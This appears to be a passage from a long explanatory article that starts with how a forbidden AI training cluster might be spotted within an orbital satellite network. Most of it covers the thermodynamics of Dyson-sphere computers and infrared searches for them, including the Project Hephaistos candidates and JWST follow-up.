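Another check is to watch a satellite as it passes through the Earth's shadow. Villarroel and colleagues searched the shadow for objects that produce their own visible light, since nothing there can reflect direct sunlight. Infrared observations could show whether a satellite cools in the shadow. With its computers off, it would start to cool as soon as it entered, and thin panels could lose roughly 10 °C a minute at first. If its radiators stayed hot, it would be running on batteries or a reactor. This check wouldn't work on some Starmind satellites, because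 their orbits will keep them in sunlight almost all the time.

The difficulty would be recognizing a forbidden computer among permitted ones. At 250 kilowatts each, about 520 satellites could supply the 130 MW that 100,000 H100s need. They would make up only 0.05% of a million-satellite network, and their heat would look the same as their neighbors'. Listening to their radio signals would reveal little, because Starmind will normally send data by laser and use radio only as a backup. Their positions might be more informative. The chips in a training run have to exchange large amounts of data, and most companies planning orbital data centers want to fly the satellites close together to keep the connections reliable. Telescopes and radar could show which satellites stay in a group, but the operator could have an ordinary commercial reason for every group.

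## What a star-powered computer would look like from outside

The million satellites that SpaceX plans for Starmind could together use up to 250 GW. A computer that ran on the Sun's entire output would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ times as much power, but it could work in much the same way. Each satellite would point its collectors at the Sun, run its processors on the electricity and shed the heat from a radiator facing away from it. Enough satellites in independent orbits would make a Dyson sphere.

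Wright worked out in his 2020 review why a solid shell around a star would fail. The star would exert no net pull on the shell, so the shell could drift until it hit the star. A shell ten meters thick would also buckle under the star's gravity unless its material were about a billion times as stiff as carbyne, the strongest material known.

### From starlight to waste heat

The swarm gives off as much power as it absorbs, but as infrared light instead of sunlight. Infrared photons carry less energy than photons of sunlight, so a swarm at 394 K emits about 15 for every one it absorbs. The operator can't store much of the energy. Wright notes that in less than 1,000 years the Sun releases enough to pull Jupiter apart atom by atom and eject it from the solar system, so a swarm that kept storing energy would eventually destroy itself.

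Suppose the satellites surround the star completely at distance R and radiate only outward. If the star's power is L, then

L = 4πR²σT⁴

Writing L in terms of the star's own radius R★ and surface temperature T★ gives

T = T★ × √(R★/R)

A sphere of satellites around the Sun at 1 AU would have a temperature of 394 K (121 °C) and shine most strongly at a wavelength of 7.4 micrometers. At four times that distance, its temperature would be half as high. A typical red dwarf, the smallest and most common kind of star, might have a surface temperature of 3,300 K and emit 0.6% of the Sun's power. A sphere 1 AU from it would be at 111 K. To reach 394 K, the satellites would have to orbit at 0.08 AU, where a complete sphere would have less than a hundredth of the area of one at 1 AU.

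If the satellites intercept only a fraction c of the starlight, called the covering fraction, their total heat falls to cL. Each satellite still receives the same light, so its temperature stays the same as long as it radiates only outward. Satellites that radiate from both faces run cooler, though they also warm one another across the swarm. For dark satellites of this kind, the equations of Huston and Wright (2021), in *Evolutionary and Observational Consequences of Dyson Sphere Feedback*, reduce to

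T = [L / (4πR²σ(2 − c))]^(1/4)

At 1 AU from the Sun, a star-powered computer would have a temperature of 335 K with a covering fraction of 10%, 356 K with 50%, and 394 K as a complete sphere. Its temperature therefore depends mainly on its distance from the star, while the covering fraction determines how much heat it emits.

### Dimmed starlight and extra infrared

To predict what a telescope would measure, Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, described any such machine with five numbers, which they named AGENT after the symbols. The first four are powers, expressed as fractions of the star's output:

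- α is the starlight that the machine intercepts.
- ε is the power it gets from other sources, such as nuclear reactors.
- γ is the heat it radiates.
- ν is the power it gets rid of in other ways, such as radio beams.
- T_waste is the temperature of the heat.

Energy conservation requires that

α + ε = γ + ν

A computer that runs on starlight and releases only heat has ε and ν close to zero, so α and γ are equal. If the swarm blocks the star evenly in all directions, the system's brightness at wavelength λ, compared with the bare star's, is

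1 − α + γ × (T★/T_waste)⁴ × B(λ, T_waste)/B(λ, T★)

where B is the blackbody brightness from Planck's law. The 1 − α is the starlight that gets through, and the rest is waste heat.

If satellites at 300 K intercept 10% of a Sun-like star's light, the star looks 10% fainter in visible light, which an astronomer could easily attribute to dust or a wrong distance. At 12 micrometers it looks 60 times as bright as it would without the satellites, and at 22 micrometers 210 times, because a star emits very little of its power at these wavelengths. Wright and colleagues give a shorter formula, 1 − α + γ(T★/T_waste)³, but it holds only at wavelengths much longer than the one where the satellites' emission peaks. In this example it would give a factor of about 710.

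The excess can appear without any dimming. A ring 1.6 million kilometers wide, 1 AU from the star, would intercept about 0.5% of the starlight. (The 2014 paper gives 0.05%, apparently by mistake.) From most directions the ring would not cross in front of the star, but at 300 K it would make the system about four times as bright at 12 micrometers. A machine with its own source of power could produce heat without blocking any starlight. In one of the paper's examples, a civilization uses a spinning black hole to turn a Jupiter mass of matter into energy over five billion years, which yields roughly the Sun's power. Few long-lived machines would run this way, because even converting all the planets' mass completely into energy would yield no more than the Sun gives off in its lifetime.

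Dimming becomes a useful sign when a swarm is nearly complete, since a swarm that covers 99% of the star lets through only 1% of its visible light. Dyson also expected irregular flickering as starlight shone through gaps between the satellites. Around the nearest stars, a sphere with a radius of 1 AU would be about an arcsecond across, large enough to see its shape through a telescope. Around more distant stars, it would look like a point of light. Wright's more detailed model of a sphere has eleven unknown properties, and he counts at most six measurements that could help determine them.

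### Bradbury's nested shells

A sphere at 394 K radiates heat that a colder machine could still use. Robert Bradbury based his design for a star-sized computer on this fact and named it after Russian nesting dolls. He presented it in *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), a manuscript he marked as unreviewed and unfinished.

The mailing-list post *Reversible computing & MBrains* summarizes a design with nested shells around a star. Each shell radiates only outward, and its waste heat powers the next shell. Each shell must be cooler than the one inside it, so it needs more area to radiate the same power. The outermost shell would be almost as cold as the 2.7 K background radiation of space. Around the Sun, even an outermost shell at 10 K would have a radius of about 1,500 AU.

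From outside, a complete set of shells would look like just the outermost shell. That shell would radiate all of the star's power at its own temperature, and observers could not tell how many times the machine had used the energy before it escaped.

### Wright's thermodynamic analysis

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, asked whether nesting shells around a star is worthwhile. To find the physical limits, he assumed nearly perfect equipment, including optical circulators, which send light arriving at one opening out through another. These would let a shell take in light from the star without sending any of its own heat back inward.

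Heat Q at temperature T carries entropy Q/T, but the same energy in thermal radiation carries 4Q/3T, a third more, because light also exerts pressure. A star with luminosity L and temperature T★ therefore supplies entropy to the machine at a rate of 4L/3T★. The radiators are colder than the star, so at temperature T they can remove entropy at a higher rate, 4L/3T. The difference is the maximum rate at which the machine can create new entropy, and how best to use it depends on the machine's purpose.

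**Computing at the Landauer bound.** Each erased bit creates at least k ln 2 of entropy, as Landauer's argument showed. Dividing the available entropy by this amount gives the highest possible rate of erasures:

r = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T★)

A complete sphere 1 AU from the Sun could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. The training run in the earlier example would use 10³⁰ erasures, so the sphere could do about 10¹⁷ such runs every second.

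The factor of 4/3, which Wright's 2020 review left out, makes each erasure seem to need only three-quarters of kT ln 2 of energy. This breaks no physical law, because the kT ln 2 bound applies to each small addition of heat. Wright suggests picturing some of that heat as leaving in parts of the radiation that are effectively colder than the surface.

If a shell at temperature T₁ sits inside one at T₂, the inner shell's computing rate is proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T★ and the outer shell's to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The 1/T₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1/T₂ − 1/T★, which is what the outer shell could achieve alone. With less than ideal engines, the inner shell lowers the total. Bradbury's design therefore has no advantage over a single shell if its computers already work at the Landauer bound.

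**Activity that turns into heat.** Most machines, and all living things, use energy in ways that have no fixed relation to entropy. What matters to them is the power they can use before it becomes heat. Wright divides the sphere's radiator into two parts. A fraction T/T★ removes the entropy that came in with the starlight, and the rest releases the heat from useful activity. The usable power is then

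W = L(1 − T/T★)

which is 93% of the star's output for the sphere at 1 AU. A second shell receives all of L again, because the first has turned everything it used back into heat. The total can therefore exceed L without creating any energy. Wright's example has five shells, and the table adds their distances and areas for a star like the Sun.

| Shell temperature | Distance from the star | Area compared with the first shell | Usable power as a share of L |
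|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 AU | 1 | 0.83 |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 120 | 0.70 |
| 100 K | 15 AU | 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 1.2 million | 0.70 |
| 10 K | 1,500 AU | 100 million | 0.67 |

Together the shells can use 3.6 times the star's output, but they require an enormous area. Inner shells need much less area than outer ones. Adding the 1,000 K shell to the 300 K shell would increase the total area by less than 1% and raise the usable power from 0.95 L to 1.53 L.

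**Work that leaves the sphere.** A machine might send most of its energy away in a radio beam, or store it as antimatter. This energy carries almost no entropy and doesn't warm the radiators, so they only have to remove the entropy of the starlight. At 1 AU they would be at 160 K and release 3% of the star's power, while the other 97% left as work. As before, nesting adds nothing. A computer would not normally work this way, because its answers carry away hardly any energy.

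Wright concludes that nested shells are not the best arrangement for computing, except for computers far less efficient than the Landauer bound. This exception may matter more than the general conclusion, because the CMOS chips that Ho and colleagues considered achievable would still release about a million times the bound in heat per operation. Cooling the chips would not reduce this heat in proportion to their temperature. A swarm of them would therefore fall under the exception, and reusing its heat would help, but the inner shell would need electronics that can release their heat at 1,000 K.

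### Why small, hot spheres do more with less

A builder with only enough material for a few satellites would favor a small sphere, because each satellite catches more light close to the star. Starlight weakens with the square of distance, while efficiency rises only slowly with distance. A satellite at 0.15 AU from the Sun, with radiators at about 1,000 K, can use 83% of the light it catches, compared with 93% at 1 AU, but it catches 42 times as much. It could therefore do about 37 times as much work as at 1 AU, enough for about 15 times as many erasures at the Landauer bound.

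By Wright's formula, the best distance for doing work is only about 1.6 times the star's radius. Around the Sun, a radiator at that distance would be at roughly 4,600 K, hot enough to melt any known material, so in practice the heat the machine can survive limits how close it can be.

As the builder adds satellites, they begin to shade one another. If their total area is A and they orbit at random at distance R from the star, they catch a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of its light, where τ = A/4πR². Wright finds that a computing swarm does best at about 70% of the distance at which the same area would form a perfect shell. That makes τ about 2, so even a finished swarm would probably let around 13% of the starlight escape.

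Enlarging a complete sphere gains little. The number of erasures per second grows with the fourth root of the area, so doubling the rate takes 16 times the material. Ordinary activity would gain hardly anything. If the material were as thick as Jupiter's mass spread over a sphere at 1 AU, raising the efficiency from 93% to 99% would take more than twice the mass of the Sun.

A hot swarm also stands out less at the wavelengths Dyson suggested. At 1,000 K, its light peaks at 2.9 micrometers. If it intercepted 10% of a Sun-like star's light, the system would be about 12 times as bright at 12 micrometers as the star alone, compared with 60 times for a swarm at 300 K.

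### When a colder sphere makes sense

Wright favors a hot computer because he assumes that material is scarce and that the builder wants a high rate of computation from each kilogram. If material were almost unlimited, a computer at the Landauer bound could perform more operations per second far from the star. His 2020 review estimates that a sphere near 4 K, about the coldest that background starlight would allow, could reach 10⁴⁹ operations per second. This is about a hundred times the rate at 1 AU, but the sphere would need about a hundred million times the area.

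The computer might also have to run cool because of the limits of its chips. Present chips slow down at around 85 °C, and a sphere around the Sun that radiates only outward would need a radius of at least 1.2 AU to stay below that temperature. Heat pumps would allow a smaller sphere, but they would use some of its power.

A builder might also want a cold sphere for its own sake. In principle, a Jupiter mass of opaque film tens of nanometers thick could cover a sphere 9,000 AU in radius. But sunlight pushes outward on anything that absorbs it, and below about 0.8 grams per square meter this push exceeds the Sun's gravity. At that density, a Jupiter mass would cover a sphere about 2,900 AU in radius, at roughly 7 K. (The review gives 30 AU and 71 K, which doesn't match its own density figure.) A film that thin would leave little room for computers. Wright thought it reasonable to search for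 spheres at 100 K and above, and considered temperatures near the minimum very unlikely unless coldness was the only aim.

### Light that returns to the star

Without circulators, a sphere sends some of its heat back to the star. The star's internal pressure and gravity are in balance, so the extra energy makes it expand. Expanding against gravity uses more heat than arrived, so the star cools. Pressure on the core drops, and nuclear fusion slows.

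Huston and Wright simulated four stars, returning between 1% and 50% of each star's light to its surface. The effect depended on how deeply the star's outer layers circulate, like boiling water, because this circulation carries the returned energy inward. A star with a fifth of the Sun's mass circulates throughout. With 50% of its light returned, its fusion power fell by nearly half and its lifetime rose from 970 billion to 1.5 trillion years. In a star like the Sun, only the outermost 2% of the mass circulates, and returning 50% of the light lengthened its lifetime by less than 1%. A star of two solar masses hardly changed.

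Most Dyson spheres would return far too little light to their stars to affect them much. A complete sphere 1 AU from the Sun would return about 0.001% of the Sun's light. *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres* (2022) gives 0.04% for a 1,000 K sphere that covers 90% of a Sun-like star. According to AAS Nova's *Searching for Megastructures*, a sphere would have to return 45% of such a star's light to change its fusion power by 1%, compared with 1.3% for a star of 0.4 solar masses. A complete sphere around a red dwarf with a 3,300 K surface would have to be at about 1,300 K to return 1.3%. That temperature is close to the range Wright favors, so an astronomer studying a hot sphere around a small star could not assume that the star inside was normal.

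### Spheres around faint stars

*Dyson spheres on H–R diagram* (Amiri, 2026) calculates where spheres around red dwarfs and white dwarfs would appear on the Hertzsprung–Russell diagram, which plots stars by luminosity and surface temperature. White dwarfs are the small, dense remains of stars that have stopped fusing hydrogen. A complete sphere has the same luminosity as its star but a much lower temperature, so enclosing a star moves it sideways on the diagram, out of the region where stars lie.

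The table covers the Sun and two of Amiri's stars. The last column shows how bright a complete 300 K sphere would look from 100 parsecs.

| Star | Power (watts) | Sphere temperature at 1 AU | Distance for a 300 K sphere | Flux density at 10 micrometers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 394 K | 1.7 AU | 7.3 Jy |
| Red dwarf, 3,300 K | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 111 K | 0.14 AU | 46 mJy |
| White dwarf, 5,000 K | 3.1 × 10²² | 37 K | 0.016 AU | 0.6 mJy |

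Few natural objects are both this cold and this luminous. A brown dwarf, which is too light to sustain fusion as a star does, is about as wide as Jupiter and would emit roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ watts at 300 K. The sphere around the white dwarf would be about a thousand times as luminous, and the one around the red dwarf more than 80,000 times. A star wrapped in dust can appear as cold and luminous as a sphere, but Amiri expects a sphere to have a smooth spectrum without the silicate features that dust often shows.

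Amiri argues that white dwarfs would make clean targets because their spectra are simple. He says spheres around them would shine mainly in the near- to mid-infrared, but at the distances in his table, 0.5 to 10 AU, the spheres would be at 12 to 71 K. Their emission would peak in the far infrared, at about 40 to 245 micrometers, which is beyond the range of WISE. Only much smaller spheres, with radii of a few million kilometers, would reach 300 K.

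These small spheres would need far less material but would also have far less power. At 300 K, a sphere around the white dwarf would have about 1/12,000 of the area of one around the Sun and could do about 1/12,000 of the computing. A builder would therefore get no more computing per square meter, but might choose a faint star for its long life or because the project was small. From 100 parsecs, the sphere around the white dwarf would be slightly too faint for WISE to detect at 12 micrometers, while the one around the Sun would be thousands of times brighter than the detection limit.

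## What infrared searches of stars and galaxies have found

No infrared search has yet found a convincing case of artificial waste heat around another star. The most detailed search narrowed about five million stars to seven candidates. Follow-up observations traced the heat of at least three of them to galaxies far behind the stars.

### How a search works

Astronomers can estimate a star's temperature from its visible and near-infrared light, and its size from that light and the star's distance. They can then easily predict how bright the star should be at longer wavelengths and check for an infrared excess.

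One example is a red dwarf that Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University, calls candidate D. In the project's third paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) give it a quarter of the Sun's radius, a surface temperature of about 3,300 K and a distance of 212 parsecs. A blackbody of that size and temperature at that distance would have a flux density of 0.12 mJy at 12 micrometers and 0.04 mJy at 22 micrometers. WISE measured 1.7 and 5.5 mJy, roughly 14 and 140 times as much. In the best-fitting model, a swarm at 178 K intercepts 16% of the star's light.

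Natural objects can produce the same pattern. A young star usually has a disk of gas and dust left over from its formation, and the dust glows in the infrared. Such stars usually show other signs of youth as well. Gas falling onto the star makes hydrogen shine at a red wavelength called Hα, the star's brightness varies, and its surface gravity is low because it is still shrinking.

Older stars can have dust too, from collisions between asteroids or planets. These debris disks normally emit less than 1% as much light as their star, while the Hephaistos candidates have an excess of 7 to 17%. Astronomers have found debris disks that bright mostly around stars more like the Sun. The few known examples around red dwarfs, nicknamed Peter Pan disks, show Hα emission.

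The extra light may also come from another object in almost the same direction. WISE blurs a point of light into a spot about 6 arcseconds wide at 12 micrometers and 12 arcseconds wide at 22 micrometers. If a star and a galaxy fall within one spot, the catalog lists their combined light as the star's, an error called source confusion. At candidate D's distance, 6 arcseconds corresponds to about 1,300 AU, while a swarm at 178 K would orbit within about 1 AU of the star.

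### From IRAS to ten candidates

The IRAS satellite made the first infrared survey of nearly the whole sky in 1983. In *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, Richard Carrigan (2009) compared IRAS spectra with those of blackbodies between 100 and 600 K. IRAS could have detected a complete Dyson sphere around a star as luminous as the Sun out to about 300 parsecs. After Carrigan removed sources that looked like known kinds of dusty star, very few candidates remained, all of them ambiguous.

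WISE was much more sensitive, and the Gaia satellite later measured the distances of a very large number of stars. Together they let astronomers look for swarms that cover only part of a star. The first Hephaistos paper, in 2022, set upper limits on how common such swarms could be among stars out to 5,000 parsecs. Most of these limits were weak, because dusty young stars look much like stars with partial swarms.

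In the second paper, Suazo and colleagues (2024) looked for individual candidates among about five million stars within 300 parsecs. WISE had detected roughly 200,000 of them at both 12 and 22 micrometers. The team compared the stars' brightness with models of a star inside a partial sphere, then rejected stars that showed signs of youth or contamination. The seven that remained, labeled A to G, are all red dwarfs.

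Korn and colleagues added three similar stars, H, I and J, because obtaining their spectra took little extra effort. These are weaker candidates because their signals at 12 micrometers were only 2.2 to 2.4 times the noise, too low for the original selection, so part of their excess may not be real.

The table lists all ten. The power is the star's total output, calculated from its radius and temperature, multiplied by the covering fraction.

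| Candidate | Distance (parsecs) | Fitted temperature | Fitted covering fraction | Power of such a swarm (watts) | Likely source of the heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 143 | 138 K | 0.08 | 4.9 × 10²³ | Probably a galaxy |
| B | 212 | 275 K | 0.07 | 1.9 × 10²³ | Very probably a galaxy |
| C | 219 | 187 K | 0.14 | 2.5 × 10²³ | Very probably a galaxy |
| D | 212 | 178 K | 0.16 | 4.2 × 10²³ | Galaxy |
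| E | 275 | 180 K | 0.08 | 6.5 × 10²³ | Galaxy |
| F | 265 | 176 K | 0.17 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | Unknown |
| G | 250 | 100 K | 0.13 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Galaxy |
| H | 270 | 130 K | 0.10 | 6.4 × 10²³ | Unknown, with a faint object nearby |
| I | 169 | 99 K | 0.15 | 3.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| J | 288 | 114 K | 0.06 | 9.3 × 10²³ | Unknown, with two faint objects nearby |

If the seven original candidates were computers, they would each use about 190 trillion to 1.9 quadrillion times as much power as a 1 GW data center. Even the weakest would use nearly ten billion times as much as humanity does. These figures are so large mainly because WISE could not have detected anything much weaker. At 200 parsecs, a 300 K source must emit about 1.7 × 10²³ watts to reach 1 mJy at 12 micrometers.

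### Spectra of ordinary stars

Korn and colleagues first checked whether the stars themselves were unusual. They derived masses, radii and surface gravities for all ten, which all looked like normal mature red dwarfs. They also took spectra of A, D, H, I and J with the Nordic Optical Telescope on La Palma and compared them with those of five well-studied red dwarfs.

Four of the five candidates had no Hα emission. Candidate I had weak emission, with an equivalent width of 2.8 ångströms. The comparison star GJ 83.1 had 2.3, and a red dwarf of this type that is still gathering gas would have more than 20. Ordinary magnetic activity is therefore a more likely cause than gas falling onto the star.

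The candidates have infrared colors similar to those of young stars whose disks have begun to clear from the inside. But without any other sign of youth, youth is a poor explanation for the colors. Korn and colleagues also tried to estimate ages from the stars' rotation, since stars spin more slowly as they get older. They found no regular changes in brightness in TESS satellite data, but TESS observes each region for only about 27 days at a time, so it can easily miss a slow rotation.

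The spectra made young stars an unlikely explanation but couldn't distinguish between a swarm, an unusual debris disk and a background galaxy. That required locating the source of the infrared light precisely.

### Radio sources and shifted images

The first clue came from radio surveys, in which Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found sources close to candidates A, B and G in 2024. Only about 0.5% of red dwarfs give off steady radio emission strong enough to detect, so finding radio sources near three of the seven candidates suggested that something besides the red dwarfs was there.

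In 2025, sharper radio images showed that the radio source near G is an active galactic nucleus, the bright surroundings of a giant black hole that is drawing in matter. The source is more than 5 arcseconds from the star and too intense for its size to be anything else. Its host is probably a hot dust-obscured galaxy, or hot DOG, a rare type in which dust absorbs most of the light from around the black hole and re-emits it in the infrared. Hot DOGs are faint at visible wavelengths and bright at 12 and 22 micrometers, so one behind a red dwarf can make the star look as if it had a swarm.

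Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then examined the other nine stars in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. At 3.4 micrometers, most of the light should come from the star. If a galaxy supplies most of the light at 12 micrometers, the center of the blurred spot should shift toward the galaxy. Astronomers can locate this center to within a small fraction of the spot's width. They have to allow for the star's motion, which for candidate A is about an arcsecond in 12 years.

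At 12 micrometers, the center of B's infrared light was 2.8 arcseconds from the star but only 0.5 arcseconds from the radio source. For C, the center was 3.7 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 arcseconds from a faint object listed in an existing catalog as 90% likely to be a galaxy. Ren and colleagues called the evidence for contamination strong in both cases.

Ren and colleagues applied the same method to 155 ordinary red dwarfs as a control. At 12 micrometers, shifts as large as those of B and C were common in the control group, so the shifts alone are weak evidence. The match with an independently detected object is much stronger evidence. The control group may also contain blends, because they chose only stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometers, and more than 99% of the ordinary red dwarfs in their sample did not meet that criterion.

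Candidate A was harder to judge. Its radio source is only about 1.3 arcseconds from the star, and deep images show no separate object. However, the candidate's infrared light was off-center even at 3.4 micrometers, and much further off-center than that of similar stars. Ren and colleagues considered a hidden galaxy highly probable.

The evidence was ambiguous for E, F, H and J. The centers of J's light at 12 and 22 micrometers were more than 7 arcseconds apart, which suggests two sources. D and I showed the least sign of contamination.

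Most candidates have no detectable radio emission, but the background galaxies could still be hot DOGs, because Ren and colleagues found radio sources for only 12 of 144 known hot DOGs. At that rate, the chance of finding radio sources for three or more out of ten would be about 4%, so the background galaxies may not all be hot DOGs.

### What JWST saw

JWST observed candidate D in July 2025 and candidate E in September. The fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports images at 5.6, 10 and 15 micrometers, with about 18 minutes of exposure at each wavelength. The images of both candidates show a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from the star.

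At 5.6 micrometers, the star supplies about 80% of the light in each case. At 15 micrometers, its share falls to about 2% for D and 10% for E, and the galaxy supplies the rest. A swarm or debris disk warm enough to explain the excess would be less than about 0.01 arcseconds across, far too small for JWST to separate from the star, so the second object in each image must be something else.

JWST's spectra confirm that the two objects are distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe has stretched their light by factors of 1.92 and 1.41, which means the light left them roughly 7 and 4 billion years ago. The galaxy behind D looks like a point and resembles a hot DOG. The one behind E is extended and clumpy, and its spectrum is typical of a galaxy forming stars rapidly.

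JWST did not rule out a much smaller swarm around either star. Candidate D's own brightness at 10 micrometers roughly matches the prediction for a bare star, but the measurement error of about 10% would still allow a 300 K swarm emitting about 3 × 10²¹ watts, or 0.1% of the star's output. For candidate E, a bright clump of the galaxy overlaps the star, so Zackrisson and colleagues could measure the star separately only at 5.6 micrometers.

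At 22 micrometers, WISE recorded about three times as much light from E as JWST's spectrum shows, a discrepancy they could not explain. They found no sign that E's brightness had changed over the WISE observations, and suggested that differences in the area measured or in background subtraction may be partly responsible.

D had seemed one of the least contaminated candidates. Its infrared center was only 0.75 arcseconds from the star, and the older images showed no sign of the galaxy that JWST found. The lack of visible contamination around F and I is therefore only weak evidence that they are uncontaminated.

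### The odds of a chance alignment

Suazo and colleagues had estimated that background galaxies could explain only a minority of their candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues went back over this calculation to find out what had gone wrong. The expected number of accidental alignments is

N = n × πr² × S

where n is the number of suitable galaxies per unit area of sky, r is the greatest separation at which WISE would confuse a galaxy with a star, and S is the number of stars searched. Suazo and colleagues took n as 15,000 per steradian (the whole sky is 12.6 steradians) and r as 3.25 arcseconds. The chance for any one star is then about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

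They multiplied this by the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths, which gives about two alignments. But a star may be in that group only because a galaxy behind it made it look bright enough to detect. Using all five million stars instead gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues consider this too high, since the 15,000 includes many galaxies that researchers would have noticed in the search's visible or near-infrared images.

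They then calculated how common hot DOGs would have to be to explain all seven candidates. There would have to be at least 0.5 per square degree if the separations go up to 3.25 arcseconds, or 6 per square degree if they stay within 1 arcsecond. (The paper prints 3.25 arcseconds for both, evidently by mistake.) Surveys have found only about 0.03 per square degree among distant galaxies and even fewer among nearby ones.

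But those surveys counted brighter galaxies. Most of the candidates are about one magnitude, or a factor of 2.5, fainter than the limit of the main survey, and Zackrisson and colleagues think the number of hot DOGs could plausibly rise tenfold over that range, which would bring the density to about 0.3 per square degree. The lower requirement is probably fairer, because the known or suspected galaxies lie between 1 and more than 5 arcseconds from their stars. The galaxy behind E also shows that other dusty galaxies can cause the same error. Chance alignments could therefore account for all seven candidates, though nobody has yet counted enough faint galaxies to be sure.

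Of the original seven, only F has no identified source for its heat. B and C still lack the spectra that would prove their neighbors are galaxies, and A is on the list of JWST targets. H, I and J are also unexplained, but their weak signals make them less interesting. Korn and colleagues now consider red background galaxies the leading explanation for all ten, which seems right.

### Searches of whole galaxies

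A civilization that built swarms around a large share of a galaxy's stars would change the light of the whole galaxy. In 1999 James Annis looked for galaxies too faint in visible light for their other properties, as they would be if swarms hid many of their stars. Griffith and colleagues (2015) used WISE to search about 100,000 galaxies for excess infrared light. They could set limits only at covering fractions of 50 to 80%, because galaxies full of dust, new stars or active black holes have similar infrared colors.

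Two studies from 2026 claim much lower limits. In January, Huang and colleagues used WISE measurements of about 20,000 nearby galaxies to set limits of 1.7 to 2.9% for swarms between 150 and 600 K. Their cap on the total heat is cautious because they treated all of a galaxy's light at 12 and 22 micrometers as possible waste heat, even though stars and dust certainly produce some of it.

The percentages are less reliable. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, whose method competes with this one, point out in *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) that Huang and colleagues divided the typical heat limit by the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way, not by that of each galaxy. Huang and colleagues also left out galaxies with the infrared colors of active black holes or intense star formation, which could have removed a galaxy full of swarms. Their result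 describes a typical quiet galaxy, so we can infer little from it about any particular one.

Curtis and colleagues studied just 129 galaxies but used measurements in 24 wavelength bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. Their model adds up the light from a galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole, with or without swarms. Swarms in the model must remove as much starlight as they return in heat, so it can't add infrared light wherever that would improve the fit. The team accepted a swarm only if it improved the fit much more than two extra adjustable numbers normally would.

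The test added artificial swarms at 300 K to the data, with covering fractions up to 50%. In elliptical galaxies, the model detected half of the swarms at covering fractions of about 4 to 5%. In spiral galaxies, which contain more dust and young stars, detecting half required a covering fraction of about 20%. With only the bands available from wide surveys, the model made no reliable detections below 15% in any type of galaxy. A search of millions of galaxies would therefore be much less sensitive than this one.

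The light from all 129 real galaxies can be explained without a swarm. For 29 elliptical and similar galaxies without a dominant active black hole, the median upper limit on the covering fraction was 0.3%. This is below the detection threshold because ruling out a swarm of a given size takes less evidence than showing that one exists. For some galaxies with dusty active black holes, the limit was much weaker, at 50 to 70%. None of the limits apply to swarms colder than 100 K.

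The tests also limit how common such civilizations can be. The model detected 112 of the 129 artificial swarms with a covering fraction of 25%. If a share f of galaxies contained real swarms of that size, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − f)¹¹², which falls to 5% when f is 2.6%. So at 95% confidence, fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have such swarms, if these 129 are representative.

Heat from a dusty active black hole can easily be mistaken for heat from a swarm, as in the nearby galaxy M77. A fit to the galaxy's total light gave a swarm covering fraction of 18%, though the evidence did not favor a swarm over ordinary dust. When Curtis and colleagues left out the central 34 arcseconds, the figure fell to 10%, with a large uncertainty. They attribute the remaining 10% to light leaking from the center. A spectrum could help distinguish dust from a swarm, because dust that glows in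 the infrared should also redden the light of nearby hydrogen gas, while a swarm would not.

In a galaxy as luminous as ten billion Suns, a covering fraction of 0.3% corresponds to about 10³⁴ watts, or 30 million times the Sun's output. A computer powered by one star would change the galaxy's total light by at most about one part in ten billion.

### The smallest project visible at the nearest stars

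WISE had to cover the whole sky, but JWST can spend hours on one nearby star. The nearest, Proxima Centauri, is a red dwarf about 268,000 AU away. In the asteroid search described earlier, JWST reliably detected sources of 1.5 µJy at 15 micrometers, where 1 GW at 300 K gives 12 mJy from a distance of 1 AU. The smallest project JWST could detect at Proxima's distance, if the star were not there, is therefore

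(1.5 µJy / 12,000 µJy) × 268,000² × 1 GW ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ W

This is nine million times the power of a 1 GW data center and about 450 times humanity's energy use, but less than a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

In practice the star's glare makes detection much harder. A blackbody of Proxima's size and temperature would have a flux density of about 0.7 Jy at 15 micrometers, more than 400,000 times JWST's limit. Satellites at 300 K would have to orbit about 0.07 AU from Proxima, or 0.05 arcseconds as seen from Earth. JWST can't separate objects closer than about 0.5 arcseconds at this wavelength, so an astronomer would have to notice that the star was slightly too bright. If the prediction for the bare star were accurate to 5%, the smallest noticeable swarm would radiate about 2 × 10²⁰ watts, which is only 0.03% of Proxima's output.

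A machine farther from its star is easier to distinguish from it, and JWST's observations of Alpha Centauri A show how much this helps. This Sun-like star is almost as close as Proxima. Beichman, Sanghi and colleagues (*Worlds Next Door*, 2025) used a mask inside the telescope to block most of the star's light. In August 2024 they detected a possible giant planet 1.5 arcseconds from the star, with a brightness of 3.5 mJy at 15.5 micrometers. They did not see it in two later attempts, though its orbit could have carried it too close to the star to see.

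A 300 K computer in the same place would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ watts to look as bright. Its radiators would have about four-fifths of Jupiter's surface area, so it would resemble a giant planet. At that distance from Alpha Centauri A, about 2 AU, starlight could keep the satellites near 300 K. The star's glare raises the smallest detectable power by a factor of more than 2,000 compared with an empty patch of sky.

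| Observation | Faintest signal | Smallest 300 K project (watts) | Compared with a 1 GW data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWST, empty sky at Proxima's distance | 1.5 µJy | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 9 million times |
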